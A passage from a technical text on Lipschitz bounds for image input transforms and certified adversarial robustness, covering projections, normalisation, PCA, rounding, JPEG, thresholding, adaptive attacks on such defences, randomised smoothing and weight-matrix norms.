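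If an image has even one black pixel, the global constant applies, but many images allow a smaller local one. Suppose the darkest pixel of an image is 0.2 and the transform is √(x + 0.01). Within a radius of 0.1, in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, no pixel falls below 0.1, so the slope is at most 1.51. If the network behind the transform tolerates changes smaller than 0.1 in its input, the global constant of 5 certifies a radius of 0.1/5 = 0.02 for the raw image. The local constant certifies 0.1/1.51 ≈ 0.066, which is valid because it is below 0.1.

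Compression can also supply the bounded range that a later step needs. In *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Balan, Singh and Zou (2017) study networks that square the absolute value of each filter output. Squaring has no global Lipschitz constant. But if no input value exceeds R in size and each filter's absolute weights sum to at most the smaller of 1/√R and 1/(2R), the values stay within R at every layer and the squaring step never increases distances. To enforce the limit on arbitrary inputs, they suggest applying R·tanh first. As written, R·tanh(x) has slope R at zero, which multiplies the bound by R. Using R·tanh(x/R) instead gives the same range with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

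### Projections and median filters

Clipping is a special case of projection, which maps each point to the nearest point of a given set. If the set is closed and convex, projection has ℓ2 constant 1. To see why, let p and q be the projections of x and y. Since the whole segment from p to q lies in the set and p is the point nearest to x, moving from p towards q cannot bring it closer to x. This means that (x − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0, and likewise (y − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

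‖q − p‖² ≤ (y − x)·(q − p) ≤ ‖y − x‖ ‖q − p‖,

and dividing by ‖q − p‖ gives the result.

The argument fails if the set is not convex. For example, projecting a number onto the set {0, 1} is rounding, which jumps at 0.5. The constant also depends on the norm. Projection onto the line through (2, 1) has the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2). Its ℓ2 constant is 1, but its ℓ∞ constant is 1.2, because it maps (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.6).

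Wavelet denoising expresses the image in an orthonormal wavelet basis, soft-thresholds the coefficients and transforms back. Both changes of basis preserve Euclidean length, and soft-thresholding has ℓ2 constant 1, so the whole denoiser also has ℓ2 constant 1.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the window around it. Adding ε to every value in a window adds ε to the median, and raising a value never lowers the median. Changing each value by at most ε therefore changes the median by at most ε, so the filter has ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant 1.

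The median filter can expand ℓ2 distances. In an image made by repeating a 3 × 3 tile with four pixels at 0.3, four at 0.7 and one at 0.5, every 3 × 3 window contains exactly one pixel at 0.5, which is its median. Raising one such pixel by 0.1, away from the border, raises the medians of all nine windows that contain it by 0.1, so the output moves an ℓ2 distance of 0.3. For k × k windows, the ℓ2 constant is at most k, since each output changes no more than the most-changed pixel in its window and each pixel lies in at most k² windows. The median filter removes isolated noise well, but its worst-case ℓ2 constant for 3 × 3 windows is three times that of averaging.

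### Standardising each image by its own statistics

Some systems standardise each image with the mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) of its own n pixel values. The transform is then no longer linear, because the divisor depends on the input. With a floor s₀ on the deviation, it is

T(x) = (x − m(x)) / max(s(x), s₀).

Subtracting the mean projects an image onto the convex set of images with mean zero. The result, u, has length √n · s(x). T returns u/s₀ if s(x) is below the floor s₀, and √n · u/‖u‖ if it is above. Both equal 1/s₀ times the projection of u onto a ball of radius s₀√n. Projections onto convex sets don't increase ℓ2 distances, so T has an ℓ2 constant of 1/s₀, which images with a deviation below the floor attain. A floor of 0.05, for example, gives a constant of 20. A higher floor improves the certificate but leaves more low-contrast images without full standardisation.

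Without a floor on the standard deviation, standardisation has no finite Lipschitz constant. If half the pixels in an image are 0.5 + t and the other half are 0.5 − t, with t > 0, swapping the two halves changes each pixel by 2t. After standardisation the pixel values are +1 and −1, so the same swap changes each pixel by 2, however small t is. The ratio of output change to input change is therefore 1/t, which is 1,000 for t = 0.001 and grows without bound as t approaches 0.

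Layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside a network in the same way, has the same problem. *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that the Jacobian grows without limit as the deviation approaches zero, and replaces layer normalisation with an operation that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the deviation. Implementations usually add a small ε to the variance s² instead and divide by √(s² + ε). *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the Jacobian's norm is then at most 1/√(s² + ε), which gives a global constant of 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. For the version with learned scales γ, *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives N · max|γ| / √ε, where N is the number of features. That bound is valid, but the factor N is unnecessary because scaling by γ multiplies distances by at most max|γ|.

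An image with good contrast has a useful local Lipschitz constant even without a floor on the standard deviation. In an image with n pixels, a perturbation of ℓ2 length r can lower the standard deviation by at most r/√n. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and a standard deviation of 0.25, a perturbation of length up to 1.4 leaves it at 0.20 or more, so the local constant within that radius is at most 5.

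### Batch normalisation with live statistics

When batch normalisation computes its statistics from the current batch instead of using frozen ones, each layer divides by a quantity that depends on the input. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that the sensitivity of such a network can grow exponentially with depth. Their network takes a batch as a matrix X, with one row per example. Each layer multiplies X by a weight matrix and rescales every column to length 1. In the main theorem, the weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve distances, and there is no activation function. For every depth m, some choice of weights still gives a Lipschitz constant from input to output of at least C·e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m.

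The proof uses two input matrices that are exponentially close. The first has linearly dependent columns, and the second has columns that are almost dependent. Multiplication by an orthogonal matrix mixes the columns, and when two columns are nearly equal, their difference is a very short vector, which normalisation stretches to length 1. Over many layers, the columns of the second matrix become well separated while those of the first remain dependent, so the outputs end up a fixed distance apart.

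The product of the weight norms in this network is 1 at every depth, so a bound that ignored the normalisation would be wrong by an exponentially large factor. Soleymani and colleagues state that adding ε to the denominator does not change the qualitative conclusion. Each layer then has a finite constant, but the product of those constants also grows exponentially with depth. With a linear classifier of norm 1 on top of the network, an exponentially small perturbation can flip a prediction whose margin does not shrink with depth.

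This is a worst case. In experiments with two features, the constructed pair showed the predicted growth, while the median and the 95th percentile over random nearby pairs stayed almost flat. Soleymani and colleagues also tested a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. Noise that changed an image's singular values but not its singular directions did much less damage than pixel-wise noise of the same energy. They interpret this as support for their mechanism, but the support is indirect because the theorem concerns the rank of a batch, while the experiment alters the singular directions of single images.

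### Scattering transforms and learned encoders

A scattering transform extracts image features with fixed wavelets, which are small oscillating filters at several scales and orientations. It convolves the image with each wavelet, takes absolute values, and repeats both steps on the results. At every stage it also outputs a local average of the current signals. *Translation-Invariant Behavior of General Scattering Transforms* (2024) derives a constant of at most 1 for the whole transform, because the wavelet step, the absolute value and the averaging each have a constant of at most 1.

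Since the transform has many branches, it matters that the limit applies to all filters of a stage together. The condition is

‖f ∗ g₁‖² + ‖f ∗ g₂‖² + … ≤ B ‖f‖² for every signal f,

where ∗ denotes convolution and the g's are the filters of one stage, including the averaging filter. The smallest such B is the stage's Bessel bound. If B = 1, the squared difference between two signals splits into a part that leaves as output and a part that continues to the next stage, and the total does not grow. Adding up all the outputs therefore gives at most the squared difference at the start.

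Balan and colleagues extend this to filters with any finite Bessel bound B. Their Lipschitz bound for the whole transform is the square root of B₁ · max(1, B₂) · max(1, B₃) ⋯, so three stages with B = 2 give √8 ≈ 2.83. A later stage with B below 1 cannot lower the bound, because part of the difference between two inputs may already have appeared in an earlier stage's output. If a stage adds the absolute values of L filter outputs, the bound grows by a factor of √L, but taking their maximum or Euclidean norm does not increase it. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a product of Bessel bounds is generally not tight for branched networks like these, and compute a bound by linear programming instead.

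Scattering also works on data that do not lie on a pixel grid. *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (2022) proves that the version with local averaging also never increases distances on such data, and that the version without it still has a finite Lipschitz constant. When the constant is at most 1, a radius certified on the scattering features is valid for the raw input without reduction.

A learned encoder is itself a network and has no such constant by default, so its L_T is the product bound of its layers or any tighter sound bound. Zeng and colleagues keep the constant at 1 by building convolutions that preserve length and following them with GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups. GroupSort maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (1, 2), so the encoder can shrink distances, although they describe it as preserving them. The certificate still holds because it only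 requires that distances never grow, which is true of sorting. On CIFAR-10, their faster certification lowers performance by 5.93% for noise with σ = 0.25 and by 1.50% for σ = 1.

A training penalty that encourages orthogonal weights does not justify setting L_T = 1. Brau and colleagues explain that the penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights approach orthogonality but may not reach it. Ten layers with a norm of 1.05 each give a bound of 1.63.

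### Dimension reduction and the claim that non-invertible transforms protect

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training data vary most and keeps only an image's coordinates along them. If the columns of W are these directions, the transform is T(x) = Wᵀx. Because WᵀW is the identity matrix, the transform's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 1. Whitening also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes the constant 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the retained directions. If σ_min is 0.01, the constant is 100.

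Reducing the dimension destroys information, and Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) proposed using this loss as a defence in *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks*. They reasoned that an attacker computes an adversarial example by following gradients from the output back to the input. If a transform in front of the network cannot be inverted, the attacker may find an adversarial point in the transformed space but cannot map it back to an image. They call a transform non-invertible if inverting it is computationally intractable or causes a large reconstruction error, and claim that a network behind such a transform withstands even attackers who know all its parameters.

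They propose two transforms. The first, a designed linear mapping, computes Cx plus Gaussian noise, where the matrix C stacks PCA directions on top of a second matrix A with highly correlated columns. For an image with p pixels, of which s are non-zero, and p_C outputs, their analysis gives bounds on the error of reconstructing x:

κ₀ σ² · s log(p/s) / p_C ≤ ‖x − x̂‖² ≤ f(C) · s log(p) / p_C.

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, κ₀ depends on the data, and f(C) depends on the matrix. The lower bound disappears when there is no noise. The correlated columns raise only the upper bound, which allows a large error but does not prove one. Both bounds concern how well someone can recover x from T(x). Neither limits how far T(x) or the network's scores move when x changes, so no certified radius follows from them.

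The second transform is DrLIM, an earlier method that trains a convolutional network to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones apart. Wang and colleagues argue that inverting DrLIM is NP-hard. They rewrite its training objective, for a linear map, as a type of quadratic problem that is NP-hard in general. But particular cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy, and for a linear map Gx, finding an input with a given output only requires solving a system of linear equations.

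An attacker does not need to recover the original image anyway, since that image is the starting point of the attack. What the attacker needs is a small change δ that moves T(x) in a harmful direction. For PCA this is simple. If a change v in the reduced space alters the prediction, then δ = Wv alters the raw image by exactly the same ℓ2 length, and

T(x + δ) = Wᵀx + WᵀWv = T(x) + v.

PCA discards any change perpendicular to the retained directions and preserves the length of any change along them. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the smallest adversarial perturbation therefore has the same length before and after the transform. Gradients also pass through the transform, since by the chain rule the gradient at the input is W times the gradient in the reduced space, where the columns of W are the retained directions. Random noise is a misleading test because reducing 784 pixels to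 100 coordinates shrinks a typical random perturbation to √(100/784) ≈ 36% of its length, but doesn't shrink one that lies along the retained directions.

Wang and colleagues accept this for PCA alone. They mapped adversarial points from the reduced space back to images, and an ordinary network misclassified 66% of them. Their remedy, stacking A beneath the PCA rows, cannot lower the Lipschitz constant, because the PCA rows already preserve length in some directions and additional rows cannot shorten the output. If the columns of A are correlated, the output can be much longer. For example, if all 784 columns were the same unit vector, A would amplify an equal brightening of every pixel by a factor of 28.

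Invertibility and contraction are separate properties, as four simple transforms show:

| Transform | Invertible? | ℓ2 constant |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every pixel | yes | 0.5 |
| Double every pixel | yes | 2 |
| Average 2 × 2 blocks | no | 0.5 |
| Keep one pixel and multiply it by 10 | no | 10 |

The MNIST results come from a weak test, although they look better than the theory. Adversarial images made for another network caused an error rate of 90% on an ordinary network and 25% on one trained on adversarial examples. The best designed linear mapping had an error rate of 26%, and DrLIM had 14%, on a test set with only five of the ten digits. Wang and colleagues did not report attacks computed through the transforms, which could raise these error rates considerably. In their adversarial training results, the error rate rose from 25% to 78% when the attack used the defended network's own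 gradients.

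## Input transforms with no finite constant

A transform whose output jumps, like the step function, has no finite Lipschitz constant, however small the jump. If the outputs on the two sides of the jump stay at least J apart, inputs a distance h apart on opposite sides give a ratio of output distance to input distance of at least J/h, which grows without bound as h shrinks. With a jump of one grey level, J = 1/255, two inputs a millionth apart give a ratio of about 3,900. Dividing the transform's output by a thousand does not help, because pairs a thousand times closer give the same ratio.

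When such a transform precedes a network, L_T is infinite and the product bound gives no robustness guarantee. The system can still be robust, since the network may give the same scores on both sides of the jump, but proving this requires a method other than the product bound.

### Rounding to fewer grey levels

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to the nearest of k evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

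Q(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number. Neighbouring levels are a step q = 1/(k − 1) apart, and Q jumps by q halfway between them.

A weaker inequality can replace the missing Lipschitz constant. Rounding moves each value by at most q/2, so it moves an image with d values by an ℓ2 distance of at most (q/2)√d. By the triangle inequality,

‖Q(x) − Q(x′)‖ ≤ ‖Q(x) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − Q(x′)‖

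≤ ‖x − x′‖ + q√d.

The extra term q√d does not shrink as x′ approaches x. The output can change by this full amount when every value in an image lies on a rounding threshold, because the formula rounds such values up and darkening the image slightly then lowers every output by a whole step. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072. Certificates for CIFAR-10 commonly use an ℓ2 test radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

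| Levels per channel | Step q | Extra term q√d |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (3-bit colour) | 1/7 | 7.9 |
| 256 (8-bit) | 1/255 | 0.22 |
| 65,536 (16-bit) | 1/65,535 | 0.0008 |

For 3-bit colour, the network behind the transform would need a certified radius of more than 8.06 to guarantee a radius of 0.14 for the raw image, which makes the inequality useless. Even rounding to 8 bits, for example after resizing, adds more than the test radius. The amount added by rounding to 16 bits is negligible.

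Rounding does have a finite constant if the attacker can submit only 8-bit images. Two different values are then at least 1/255 apart, and in the worst case a change of one grey level moves the output by 1/7, so the constant is 255/7 ≈ 36.4. A radius of 0.4 after the transform therefore becomes 0.011 at the input, which is enough to cover changing seven of the 3,072 values by one grey level each.

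A local certificate can do better for some images. If every value lies farther than r from the nearest rounding threshold, no perturbation of size up to r, in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, changes the rounded image. The network then receives the same input and returns the same prediction, whatever its weights. With 8 levels, however, no value is more than 1/14 ≈ 0.071 from a threshold, and the certificate fails if even one value is within r of a threshold. If values were spread evenly, each would have a 5% chance of lying within one grey level of a threshold, and an image with 3,072 values would almost always contain at least one such value.

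Chen, Wu and colleagues extend the certificate to images with a few values near a threshold. For each value, they list the levels it could reach under an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, and run the network on every combination. With levels 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, only values between 0.4 and 0.6 can switch, so an image with ten such pixels requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks. If the network classifies every combination correctly, no perturbation of size up to ε can cause a misclassification.

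This works well on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With two levels, they certified 96.43% of the test images for ε = 0.1, but only 24.96% for 0.2 and 4.31% for 0.3. The share fell mostly because the calculation became too long. At ε = 0.3, they gave up on 95.67% of the images because each had more than 2²⁵ combinations. Their attack at the same ε left 97.24% of the predictions correct, so the true share of robust predictions is between 4% and 97%.

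The calculation is infeasible on CIFAR-10 because, by their count, a typical image can turn into about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded images with a 300-colour palette, compared with about 2⁴⁷ for a typical MNIST digit with two levels.

### JPEG quantisation

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds frequency coefficients instead of pixel values. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns. The weights are the coefficients. JPEG divides each one by a step size from a table, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies by the step size again when it decodes the image. Fine patterns usually get larger steps, so many of their coefficients become zero.

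The orthonormal DCT preserves Euclidean length, so the argument for pixel rounding also applies here. Ignoring colour conversion and the final rounding of pixels, the extra term is √(q₁² + q₂² + …), where qᵢ is the step size for the i-th coefficient in the image. If all steps were 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, a 32 × 32 greyscale image would have an extra term of 40/255 × √1,024 ≈ 5.0. When a single coefficient crosses its threshold, the decoded block moves by an ℓ2 distance of 40/255 ≈ 0.16, spread over all 64 pixels.

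The local certificate must account for the DCT, which transforms the perturbation before the thresholds apply. An ℓ2 perturbation of length r changes each coefficient by at most r. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can change the coefficient for a block's average brightness by 8r, because its DCT basis vector has 64 entries of 1/8. Coefficients must therefore lie up to eight times farther from their thresholds to guarantee the same radius in ℓ∞.

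### Hard thresholding and the K largest coefficients

Hard thresholding sets every value with |x| ≤ c to zero and keeps the others, so unlike soft thresholding it jumps by c at the threshold. If a > c and |b| ≤ c, the outputs differ by a, which is at most |a − b| + c. The same bound holds in every other case. For d values, the substitute inequality therefore has an extra term of c√d, the same as for rounding with step c.

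Another transform keeps the K coefficients with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. It has no fixed threshold, since whether a coefficient is kept depends on the others. With K = 1, for example, (0.50, 0.49) becomes (0.50, 0). Raising the second entry by 0.02 gives (0.50, 0.51), which becomes (0, 0.51), so the output moves by 0.71. The jump occurs wherever the K-th and (K+1)-th magnitudes are equal. Its size is √2 times their common value, so it is small if the coefficients outside the K largest are small.

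Unlike rounding, both of these transforms let part of a small perturbation through. As long as the same coefficients survive, each transform is a projection onto fixed coordinates and has a local ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. For top-K selection, let g be the gap between the K-th and (K+1)-th magnitudes. A perturbation e can swap coefficients i and j only if |e_i| + |e_j| ≥ g. The left side is at most √2 ‖e‖₂, so no swap can occur while ‖e‖₂ < g/√2. If the coefficients belong to an orthonormal basis and the network behind the transform has a certified radius of R_z, the certified radius for the raw image is the smaller of R_z and g/√2.

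### Adaptive attacks on input transforms

Rounding has zero slope except at its jumps, so an attack that follows gradients from the scores back to the image receives no signal. The system can then look robust even when it is not. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Many early evaluations of input transforms used attacks not designed for the defence being tested.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. One example is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. It computes the scores with the real transform but computes gradients with a smooth function in its place. The simplest replacement is the identity. For rounding, Chen, Wu and colleagues use a weighted average of the levels that gives nearby levels the most weight.

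Chen, Wu and colleagues report that preprocessing defences worked well against older attacks but then failed against BPDA on typical datasets. They write that by 2018 such defences were generally thought unable to withstand strong attacks like BPDA. They explain why rounding fails on CIFAR-10 using tests in which they placed it in front of an ordinary network and allowed each value to change by at most 2/255.

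| Levels per channel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% |
| 256 (no reduction) | 95.01% | 4.20% |

Coarser levels make it harder for an attack to change a pixel's rounded value, but they destroy too much of the image. With 8 levels, retraining the network on rounded images raised its accuracy under attack to 28.13%. Chen, Wu and colleagues also chose the levels from the data, using the most frequent colours or the centres of clusters, and found little improvement on complex datasets. Rounding also added little to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. With an attack budget of 8/255, rounding to 8 levels raised such a network's accuracy under attack from 45.50% to 46.80%.

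MNIST was an exception. With an ordinary network and a budget of 0.3, rounding to two levels raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39%. The local certificates confirm that part of the protection on MNIST is real, at least for smaller budgets.

### The sparsifying front end

In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) give a theoretical argument for top-K selection as a defence. They assume that an image with N values needs only K non-zero coefficients in some orthonormal basis, such as wavelets. The front end keeps the K largest coefficients and converts them back into an image. They claim that this multiplies the effect of an ℓ∞ attack by roughly K/N, which is 1/50 if the front end keeps 2% of the coefficients.

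The claim concerns a linear classifier with score wᵀx. Without a front end, the best ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels N. Let P be the projection onto the K retained directions. An attacker who ignores the front end still uses the signs of w, but the score shifts by only about εK times the average absolute weight, which is about K/N of the original shift. An attacker who knows the front end uses the signs of Pw and shifts the score by ε‖Pw‖₁. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that this is at most K · polylog(N)/N of the original shift, where polylog(N) stands for a power of log N. The bound requires basis functions concentrated on few pixels, which favours wavelets over the DCT.

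Both theorems assume that the weights are random and independent, and they hold with probability approaching 1 as the dimensions grow. Training can break this assumption. If w lies entirely in the retained directions, then Pw = w and the front end reduces nothing. The classifier in the paper's experiments, a linear support vector machine, was retrained on sparsified images, so its weights are a weighted sum of those images. The factor K/N is also specific to ℓ∞. For the same random weights, the worst ℓ2 attack shifts the score by ε‖Pw‖₂ instead of ε‖w‖₂, a reduction by a factor of only about √(K/N), or to about 1/7 when 2% of the coefficients are kept.

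The analysis also assumes that the perturbation does not change which coefficients the front end retains. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that this holds if

λ > 2ε · max ‖ψ_k‖₁,

where λ is the smallest retained magnitude and the ψ_k are the basis functions. A basis function spread evenly over 16 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 4, so for ε = 0.1 every retained coefficient would have to exceed 0.8. The proof also relies on the discarded coefficients being exactly zero. In real images they are not, and the gap g has to take the place of λ.

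In tests that separated the digits 3 and 7 with a linear SVM, an attack of size 0.1 reduced accuracy from 98.64% to 0.25%. When the front end retained 2% of the coefficients, accuracy was 98.37% against an attacker who ignored the front end and 95.37% against one who knew about it. For larger budgets, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one, because it targeted coefficients that the front end no longer retained. Updating the retained set after each step made the informed attack stronger again.

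The same weakness appeared with a convolutional network for all ten digits. A shorter paper by the same group, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), reports 84.04% worst-case accuracy against single-step attacks with ε = 0.25. The later paper tested projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and projects the image back whenever it exceeds the perturbation limit. With 100 random starts and a smaller limit of 0.2, PGD reduced accuracy to 65.48% when it kept the original set of coefficients and to 61.04% when it updated the set. Accuracy without the front end was 5.12%, so the measured improvement is large, but it was shown only on MNIST and is not certified.

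### The forged function

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, place a hard threshold inside the network and attribute its benefit to a smaller Lipschitz constant. Their "forged function" sets a value to zero if its magnitude is at most c and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In convolutional networks, it sits before the convolutions of each residual block. It is therefore not an input transform, but a jump inside the network breaks the product bound just as one at the input does. The threshold c for each layer is a fixed fraction of the largest value the layer produces on training images. Setting it takes one pass over those images and no retraining.

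They added the function to networks that others had trained adversarially, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of three gradient-based attacks and one that uses only the network's outputs. In the main tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the fraction was 1/256 and the ℓ∞ budget was 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
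| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% → 93.20% | 70.69% → 71.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 74.97% | 42.67% → 44.00% |

On ImageNet, with half the budget, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.56% to 60.04%, a small gain with almost no downside. With a fraction of 1/128, five other CIFAR-10 models gained between 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points.

The theoretical argument starts from an "empirical Lipschitz constant", the largest value of ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ over a set of observed inputs x. This quantity compares the size of an output with the size of its input, whereas a Lipschitz constant compares differences between outputs with differences between inputs. For example, if W is the single row (10, −10) and both entries of every observed input are equal, then Wx is always 0 on those inputs and so is the empirical constant. But changing the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes the output by 2, about 14 times the length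 of the input change.

Chen, Chen and colleagues then point out that setting entries of x to zero has the same effect as setting the matching columns of the matrix to zero, which cannot increase its largest eigenvalue. This is correct for one input. Two nearby inputs can zero different columns, however. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each entry of x that survives and a 0 for each entry that does not, and let D′ be the same for x′. The difference between the outputs is

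WDx − WD′x′ = WD(x − x′) + W(D − D′)x′.

The first term is at most ‖W‖ ‖x − x′‖, as the argument requires. The second vanishes if thresholding zeroes the same entries in both inputs, but otherwise it need not shrink as the inputs approach each other. With a single weight of 3 and a threshold of 0.1, the inputs 0.1 and 0.1001 give outputs of 0 and 0.3003, a ratio of 3,003, whereas the layer without the threshold has a Lipschitz constant of 3. Thresholding therefore makes the constant infinite, and the argument supports only a local bound for perturbations that cross no threshold.

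If a lower Lipschitz constant does not explain the gain, gradient masking might explain part of it, since the function has slope zero below its threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue against this because iterative attacks still did more damage than single-step ones, accuracy fell to zero for large budgets, and adversarial images made for the original networks did not defeat the modified ones. Passing these checks does not rule out masking, and other results in the paper suggest that gradients did become less informative. Before one CIFAR-10 model was modified, its accuracy was 58.98% under the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack and 60.04% under AutoAttack. With the largest recommended threshold, its accuracy was 80.92% under Carlini–Wagner but only 61.96% under AutoAttack. For most of the models, the difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack also grew with the threshold.

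AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because it can miss adversarial examples. If it misses more of them on the modified network, the difference between the two scores overstates the benefit.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) test a similar method more directly in *MeanSparse*. Their operator replaces values close to a channel's mean with the mean, which is a hard threshold centred on the mean instead of on zero. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 71.41% on the CIFAR-10 model in the table above, and from 73.71% to 75.28% on a stronger model. They acknowledge that the operator masks gradients, so they designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes the operator would block. On a smaller network, the operator raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 51.56% to 55.50%, and the adaptive attack reduced it only to 55.26%. An attack that needs no gradients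 also succeeded less often with the operator.

Most of the gain therefore survived the adaptive attack by Amini and colleagues, which makes it less likely that the gain was only apparent. The operator did almost nothing for a network without adversarial training, whose accuracy at 8/255 was at most 0.01% with or without the operator. Amini and colleagues suggest that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but remain useful to an attacker. This explanation does not require a Lipschitz constant or provide a certificate.

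### Averaging over noise

Adding random noise to the raw image and averaging the resulting scores restores a finite Lipschitz constant, even if the transform is discontinuous. Let s(x) be the score of one class for the whole system, transform included, with values between 0 and 1. The averaged score is

S(x) = E[s(x + η)],

where E denotes the average over Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Moving x only shifts the bell curve that weights the values of s, and because the bell curve is smooth, S is smooth too. Its rate of change in a direction u of length 1 is

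E[s(x + η) · uᵀη] / σ².

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest when s is 1 wherever uᵀη is positive and 0 elsewhere. The quantity uᵀη is an ordinary Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, and the average of its positive part is σ/√(2π). Dividing by σ² gives an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most

1 / (σ√(2π)).

For σ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.80. A step function attains it, because averaging turns the step into a smooth curve with this slope at its centre. The bound does not depend on the size of the jumps or the network's weights.

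If the top two averaged scores are 0.9 and 0.1, each can change by at most 0.80 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so the certified radius is 0.8 / (2 × 0.80) ≈ 0.50. The earlier formula for randomised smoothing gives 0.64 for the same scores, because the averaged score changes more slowly when it is far from one half. The noise has to be added before the transform. Adding it afterwards makes the average a smooth function of T(x), but T(x) still jumps when x changes.

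The certificate applies only to the averaged classifier. Chen, Chen and colleagues used randomised smoothing as one of their checks and found slightly better certified robustness with the forged function on all but one of the models they plotted. That result does not certify the networks they tested with AutoAttack, which classify each image once, without noise.

Averaging with a larger σ lowers the Lipschitz constant but hides more of the image, so the network usually has to train on noisy images and still loses accuracy. The noise may also change how the transform behaves. For example, top-K selection can keep coefficients that are mostly noise. As with the noisy votes described earlier, the system must process many noisy copies of each image, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

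The guarantee is also much weaker in ℓ∞. For an input of 3,072 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.012, or about 3/255. The AutoAttack tests allow perturbations of up to 8/255.

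## Choosing and computing the norm of a weight matrix

When the input transform has a finite Lipschitz constant, the other factors in the product bound come from the network's layers, mainly the operator norms of their weight matrices. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, these norms can be computed with simple sums. The spectral norm needs an iterative method, and the most common one, power iteration, underestimates the norm if it stops early.

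### Four norms of one matrix

In ℓ1, the operator norm of a weight matrix is its largest absolute column sum. Changing input j by v_j changes the outputs by a total of at most |v_j| times the absolute sum of column j, and an attacker can reach the bound given by the norm by changing only the input with the largest column sum. In ℓ∞, the operator norm is the largest absolute row sum. If no input changes by more than ε, output i changes by at most ε times the absolute sum of row i. It changes by exactly that much when each input changes by ε with the same sign as its weight in row i.

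The spectral norm, the matrix norm induced by ℓ2, is the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is an upper bound on it that is quick to compute. It also equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where the σ's are the singular values, so it is at least as large as the largest of them.

For the earlier example matrix A, with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1), the four values are:

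| Norm | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute column sum (ℓ1) | 2 + 1 in both columns | 3 |
| Largest singular value (ℓ2) | √8 | 2.83 |
| Largest absolute row sum (ℓ∞) | 2 + 2 in the first row | 4 |
| Frobenius | √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) | 3.16 |

The three operator norms measure perturbations differently, so the smallest does not necessarily give the best certificate. Only the Frobenius norm substitutes for another entry in the table, the spectral norm, which it overestimates here by 12%.

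The Frobenius norm overestimates the spectral norm by a factor that grows with the size of the matrix. A 1,000 × 1,000 orthogonal matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √1,000 ≈ 31.6. If the entries are instead independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the spectral norm is about 63 and the Frobenius norm is about 1,000. For five such layers, using the Frobenius norm makes the product of the norms about a million times larger.

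The bound used earlier for interpolation is the square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum. It gives √12 ≈ 3.46 for A, which is worse than the Frobenius norm, but it gives 1 for an identity matrix of any size. Both bounds are sound, so one can compute both and keep the smaller. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* also mentions a cruder bound, the largest absolute entry times the square root of the number of entries, which is 2 × √4 = 4 for A.

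### Mixed norms and the cost of conversion

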